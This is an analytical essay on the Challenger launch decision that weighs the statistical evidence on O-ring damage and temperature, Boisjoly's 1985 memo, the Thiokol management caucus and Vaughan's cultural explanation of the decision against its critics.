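The Commission made Tufte's comparison in 1986. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them, so three of 19 is a fairer count. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250.

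The higher leak-check pressure could explain some of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure in the field joints. Fifteen flights followed that change. The Commission wrote that more than half of them had field-joint damage, but its table lists only six. Those six are all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the probability of that pattern would be about 1 in 90. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence for a temperature effect, because they draw the line between cold and warm after seeing the results. They also exclude the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather but had a better secondary seal.

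In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk using logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of damage, ln(p/(1 − p)), change linearly with temperature. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%, which is still alarming for a crewed vehicle.

Their paper also says that a roughly U-shaped plot of the damaged flights alone played an important part in the teleconference. This is probably a mistake, though others have repeated it. The plot requires temperatures for seven flights, and the charts gave only two.

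The 13% estimate is a long extrapolation. It is for a joint at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any in the flight data, which run from 53°F to 81°F. Those data don't show whether the same curve holds at 31°F. Jackson fitted a similar model, which predicts damage to about four of the six primary field-joint O-rings at 36°F, but its 95% intervals run from one ring to all six. Those intervals understate the uncertainty, because 36°F was the air temperature at launch and the failed joint was colder.

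The type of damage also matters. Wujek fitted a straight line to the erosion depths in Lighthall's table. The table omits the January 1986 flight that had erosion at 58°F, and it counts 61-A as zero because that flight had only blow-by in its field joints. The correlation is about −0.56, so temperature accounts for roughly 31% of the variation. Extrapolated to 29°F, the line gives an average erosion depth of 0.025 to 0.105 inches at 95% confidence.

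Wujek thinks this much uncertainty should have been enough to cancel the launch. But Thiokol believed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and even the top of Wujek's range is below that. A manager who trusted the limit could have looked at this graph and approved the flight. The limit applied only to a ring that sealed, and Boisjoly doubted that a cold ring would. He and his co-authors are right that a measure of damage can fail to show this danger.

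### Would Thiokol's managers have listened?

Tufte is right that the charts were poor, but his claim that a good one would certainly have stopped the launch is much harder to defend. It does have some support. Thiokol's managers justified their reversal partly by calling the temperature data inconclusive, which would have been harder to say with his scatterplot in front of them. Fewer people needed persuading than Tufte implies, because Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. A chart only had to keep Thiokol's managers from changing their minds, and Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, seemed reluctant to drop it.

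The rationale that Kilminster read out after the caucus is evidence against Tufte. In it, the managers accepted that colder O-rings would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might pass the primary O-ring than on 51-C. They had therefore already accepted most of what the scatterplot would have shown them. They relied instead on the ring's tolerance for erosion and on the secondary O-ring, which they said would seal if the primary did not. No earlier flight had tested that claim at anything like 29°F, so a chart of past flights could not have refuted it.

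The University of Wisconsin course note *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017) suggests that bad decision-making can override good analysis. The writer David Epstein goes further. In a passage quoted in Rodriguez and Albright's (2020) slides on the accident, he argues that NASA's real mistake was relying too much on quantitative analysis. The engineers had physical evidence that they could not quantify, and Marshall's managers kept asking for numbers. A scatterplot might have satisfied the managers, but it would still have been unreasonable of them to insist on numbers.

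The managers in Utah had also seen visual evidence that they could understand without statistics. During the caucus, Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease in front of them and told them not to ignore what the pictures showed, but by his account nobody answered.

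## Did managers knowingly take the risk?

Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in writing six months before he showed them those photographs. On 31 July 1985, after Thiokol had found the nozzle joint whose primary O-ring never sealed, he sent Lund a memo. The Online Ethics Center's set of teaching documents, *Supporting Materials*, includes the full text. Boisjoly wrote that the same thing could happen in a field joint, and that it would then be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary O-ring could not keep up with the opening gap. He wrote that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". He also described his "honest and very real fear" that Thiokol could lose a flight and the launch pad if it did not put a dedicated team on the problem. His manager, Jack Kapp, countersigned the memo.

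Boisjoly was asking for people and time, not for NASA to stop flying. The existing seal team was unofficial and, he wrote, "essentially nonexistent". Its official successor had five full-time members. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that broken test machines and competing priorities had delayed the team's measurements of cold O-rings by three months. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames managers who let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters. He did not accuse Marshall's engineers of indifference. They reviewed the team's progress regularly and visited when they thought it was too slow.

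Vaughan's reading of "catastrophe" as a standard failure category does not fit the rest of Boisjoly's memo. The category describes how bad a failure would be, but "jump ball" is a judgement about how likely it is, and no formal category includes "very real fear". Vaughan also found that people at NASA usually expressed serious worry through euphemisms such as "a bad day". By that standard, "loss of human life" was unusually blunt. She discusses how NASA's staff would have understood the memo, but Boisjoly addressed and copied it only to people at Thiokol.

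She is more convincing about what Boisjoly was willing to accept in 1985. He testified that his first-hand report on 51-C had helped persuade NASA to keep flying. His "comfort basis" was a test in which the O-ring stayed in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds.

### What happened in the caucus

Boisjoly and Jerry Mason, who ran Thiokol's operations in Utah, both described the caucus under oath on 25 February 1986, and they agree on the main events. According to Boisjoly, Mason began by saying they needed a management decision. Arnold Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint for the managers, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly then tried to make the case with the photographs. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and polled only Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the head of the space division.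 All three supported launching.

Mason explained the remark about hats by saying that nobody could calculate how slowly a cold O-ring would move, so the decision required judgement. When Rogers asked whether Mason had pressed a subordinate to change his mind, Mason said he hoped not, but that people could interpret it that way. He had not polled the engineers because he already knew they would not be unanimous.

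Boisjoly's later accounts describe the same events but are harsher about the managers. In *Telecon Meeting*, he describes their "cold stares" and says that Mason quietly asked the other managers whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and nobody answered. Neither detail is in the account of the caucus that Boisjoly gave the Commission that day in February. He said then that the managers had made "a very tough decision" under a lot of pressure, and he accepted their right to make it after hearing the engineers. In the later essay, he calls the caucus an "unethical decision-making forum" that resulted from "intense customer intimidation".

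His curriculum vitae lists a December 1987 paper with the same title as the essay, so he had probably reached this harsher view within two years of the accident. The testimony is the safer source for what people said and did, but it may not be the more candid one about motives, because Boisjoly still worked for Thiokol when he gave it.

### McDonald and the pressure on Thiokol

McDonald heard the teleconference at Kennedy Space Center. He testified that Hardy was "appalled" by the advice not to launch, and that Mulloy objected to setting new launch criteria the night before a flight and asked when they would ever fly. In McDonald's 2009 book, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, Mulloy shouts, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" In *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Little quotes the line and largely accepts McDonald's account.

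When NASA asked for a signed recommendation, McDonald refused to sign it and said it would have to come from Utah. He later stressed that nobody had overruled him. He had wanted the engineers who knew the joint best to decide, and chose not to sign a decision he considered management's. After the call he gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, the ice on the pad, and seas of up to 30 feet that were driving the recovery ships towards shore. He said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. They told him these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns.

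McDonald had been less clear during the call. He had pointed out that cold would affect the primary O-ring more than the secondary, which the leak check had already pushed towards its sealing position. He meant this as something to weigh, but some listeners thought he was supporting the launch, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused. Mason testified that this comment, more than NASA's displeasure, prompted the caucus. That explanation suited Mason because it made the reversal look like Thiokol's own idea, but Boisjoly's confusion makes it more believable.

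Thiokol also had a lot of business at stake. According to Little's summary of McDonald's book, NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract for the next batch of motors. Together these could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. McDonald had been at Marshall the week before the launch, negotiating a later contract. The Online Ethics Center's unsigned *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* gives fear of losing the sole contract as the reason for the reversal, but cites no evidence. Mason testified that cost "definitely had no bearing" and that nobody discussed the schedule in the caucus. He did say Thiokol was proud of having supported every launch so far.

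Little concludes that managers at both NASA and Thiokol put business and production ahead of safety. The evidence shows that they had a motive to do so, but not that it determined their decision to launch. An accident would have hurt Thiokol far more than a short delay, so a manager who expected an accident had no commercial reason to launch. Concern about the contracts could have swayed only someone who already thought an accident unlikely, but it could still have mattered a great deal, perhaps without the managers noticing.

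### What would make it deliberate?

People who call the decision deliberate may mean that managers knowingly broke rules, that they knowingly accepted more risk for the sake of the schedule or a contract, or that they chose to give a warning less weight than it deserved. The evidence differs for each claim.

There is little evidence that anyone knowingly broke a rule that night. McDonald thought NASA should never launch below 40°F, which he took to be the motor's lower limit. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald checked the specification after the accident and found that it did, though he thought this might be an oversight. A separate specification required the shuttle to be able to launch from 31 to 99°F. Thiokol approved a launch with a forecast of 26°F, but McDonald did not learn of the 31°F limit until later.

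The managers came closest to breaking a rule when they relied on the secondary O-ring. Sally Ride told Mason that NASA's formal rating did not allow them to count it as a backup. He answered that they knew why NASA had changed the rating, and believed that the ring still worked as a backup until the joint rotated. The engineers' charts included the same point, but the engineers feared that cold would delay sealing too long.

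Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, accepts most of Vaughan's case but objects that people can follow rules and still do wrong. He finds no clear evidence that anyone used the rules as cover. But he thinks Vaughan too often assumes what she needs to prove. He also thinks she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than it appeared. The July memo supports him on this last point. He suggests, too, that Thiokol's position as a contractor affected what it was willing to say, since it raised the problem of cold that day only after NASA asked.

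The managers knowingly accepted some extra risk, as their written rationale shows. But they did not think this made the flight unsafe, and even Boisjoly was not certain of disaster. The next morning he told Thompson that he hoped for a safe flight, but that he also hoped the seals would come back almost burned through, so that someone with authority would stop the flights.

The managers' reason for accepting the risk is harder to establish. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, asked Mason why Thiokol could not wait a day. Mason said they would not have gained any more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna replied, and Mason agreed. Cecil Houston, Marshall's manager at Kennedy, had said on the call that mornings in the fifties would probably return by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch. Following the engineers' advice would therefore have required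 only a short delay, and Mason named no benefit that made the risk worth taking. This makes pressure from the schedule or the customer a plausible explanation, but does not show that anyone consciously traded safety for either.

Vaughan replies, in a passage that Little quotes, that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald, Boisjoly and Feynman, did not accuse anyone of knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule. The lack of an accusation is weak evidence of what the managers were thinking, and the passage is mainly about managers at NASA, not Thiokol. Boisjoly comes close to making such an accusation in a later essay, where he calls one line of Thiokol's rationale "a lie" because it cited an engineering assessment that he says nobody made during the caucus.

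There is much better evidence that Thiokol's managers chose not to give the warning the weight it deserved. Mason knew that Boisjoly and Thompson, two of the company's leading experts on the seals, still strongly opposed the launch. He also knew that Thiokol had not finished the tests needed to measure how cold affected the timing of the seal. When Feynman asked how he could be confident that erosion would not reach three times the amount seen on 51-C, Mason said that this was the judgement they had to make. The managers approved a launch at 29°F without deciding what temperature would be too cold.

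The managers also applied a double standard. They called the engineers' evidence inconclusive because the engineers could not quantify the danger. But they could not quantify the safety of the joint either, and they treated that as a reason to use their own judgement.

### Who had to prove what?

McDonald was used to defending even very minor defects at readiness reviews. He testified that on 27 January Thiokol instead had to prove that it was not ready to fly. Boisjoly had the same impression. Feynman pointed out to him that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints held the next day.

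In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) argues that those who wanted to launch should have had to prove it was safe. He quotes Vaughan's view that the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol's position had shifted. Mason's testimony helps explain this, because he said NASA always tested whatever position the contractor took. Usually the contractor said it was ready, so NASA looked for weaknesses in the case for flying, but this time Thiokol advised waiting and NASA challenged that advice instead.

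This could explain how the burden of proof shifted without anyone intending it, but it doesn't justify the result. An unnecessary delay would have set the launch back a day or two, whereas a wrong decision to launch could kill seven people, so it was unreasonable to demand evidence as strong for delaying as for launching.

Allinson argues from a duty to justify any change to the status quo, which doesn't help much during a countdown, when either launching or stopping could count as the change. A better argument is that NASA's own practice required contractors to show that their hardware was ready. Boisjoly argues in *Telecon Meeting* that, by NASA's own rules, Mulloy's statement that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

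### Were the engineers unanimous?

Allinson writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying. The testimony contains no sign of such a vote, and Boisjoly said nobody polled him. But Thiokol seems to have been united before the caucus. Boisjoly thought the original recommendation was unanimous, and Mason said everyone agreed with it at that stage.

After that, only Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing. Mason thought Kapp and another colleague supported the launch and Russell was neutral, but he was judging partly from their manner. Russell later regretted not telling NASA about the dissent, which suggests Mason may have misread him.

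Vaughan's count of seven opponents among the 15 working engineers on the call contradicts Allinson's claim, but it doesn't show that anyone argued for the launch at the time. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in Utah spoke in favour of it, and that some colleagues said only afterwards that they would support the decision. Some engineers may have stayed silent out of deference. Vaughan quotes one who told investigators he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything."

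### Does culture excuse the decision?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*, objects that Vaughan substitutes culture for power. The caucus partly supports this objection. Mason could leave the engineers out of the poll, Lund was his subordinate, and Thiokol depended on NASA for its contract. Vaughan does not ignore hierarchy, since she counts accepting it as part of engineers' professional culture. But treating hierarchy as culture makes it easy to overlook that Mason used his authority against particular people at a particular moment. Still, his use of power does not show that he knew the launch was unsafe, because a manager can overrule experts while sincerely believing that they are wrong.

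Allinson thinks the word "mistake" suggests a harmless slip and hides who was responsible. He cites Vaughan's own statement that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system", and her evidence that they cut safety staff and testing. He adds that NASA had chosen the joint design that ranked last of four for engineering, and that nobody told the astronauts about the O-ring problem.

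These charges are serious, but they concern different people and different decisions. The officials who cut the safety staff were not on the teleconference. According to the sentence Allinson quotes, they were treating an experimental shuttle as an operational one, so a deliberate cut could still rest on a mistaken belief. Vaughan also holds senior leaders responsible for the conditions in which others had to make decisions. Allinson's evidence therefore better supports the claim that top NASA officials deliberately weakened safety than the claim that Thiokol's managers knowingly took the risk.

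He is more persuasive when he attacks Vaughan's claim that the participants were unlikely to have decided differently, given their cultures. Boisjoly made a similar complaint when he read her draft, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan reports that he felt her explanation had taken away his capacity to act. Boisjoly had good reason to object, because he had acted, and for part of the evening Thiokol's managers had agreed with him. Vaughan herself notes that the booster engineers who opposed this launch had previously initiated a two-month delay, so their culture clearly did not make it impossible to stop a flight.

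Explaining a decision by culture can reduce the blame if people had no reasonable way to see their error, but it does not automatically excuse the decision. This is a better defence of the managers' confidence in the joint before 27 January than of their conduct that night, when two experts were telling them what might be wrong. Vaughan is mainly concerned with prevention, and argues that replacing individuals would not be enough because new managers under the same pressures would make similar decisions. She may be right, but Mason was still responsible for polling only the managers.
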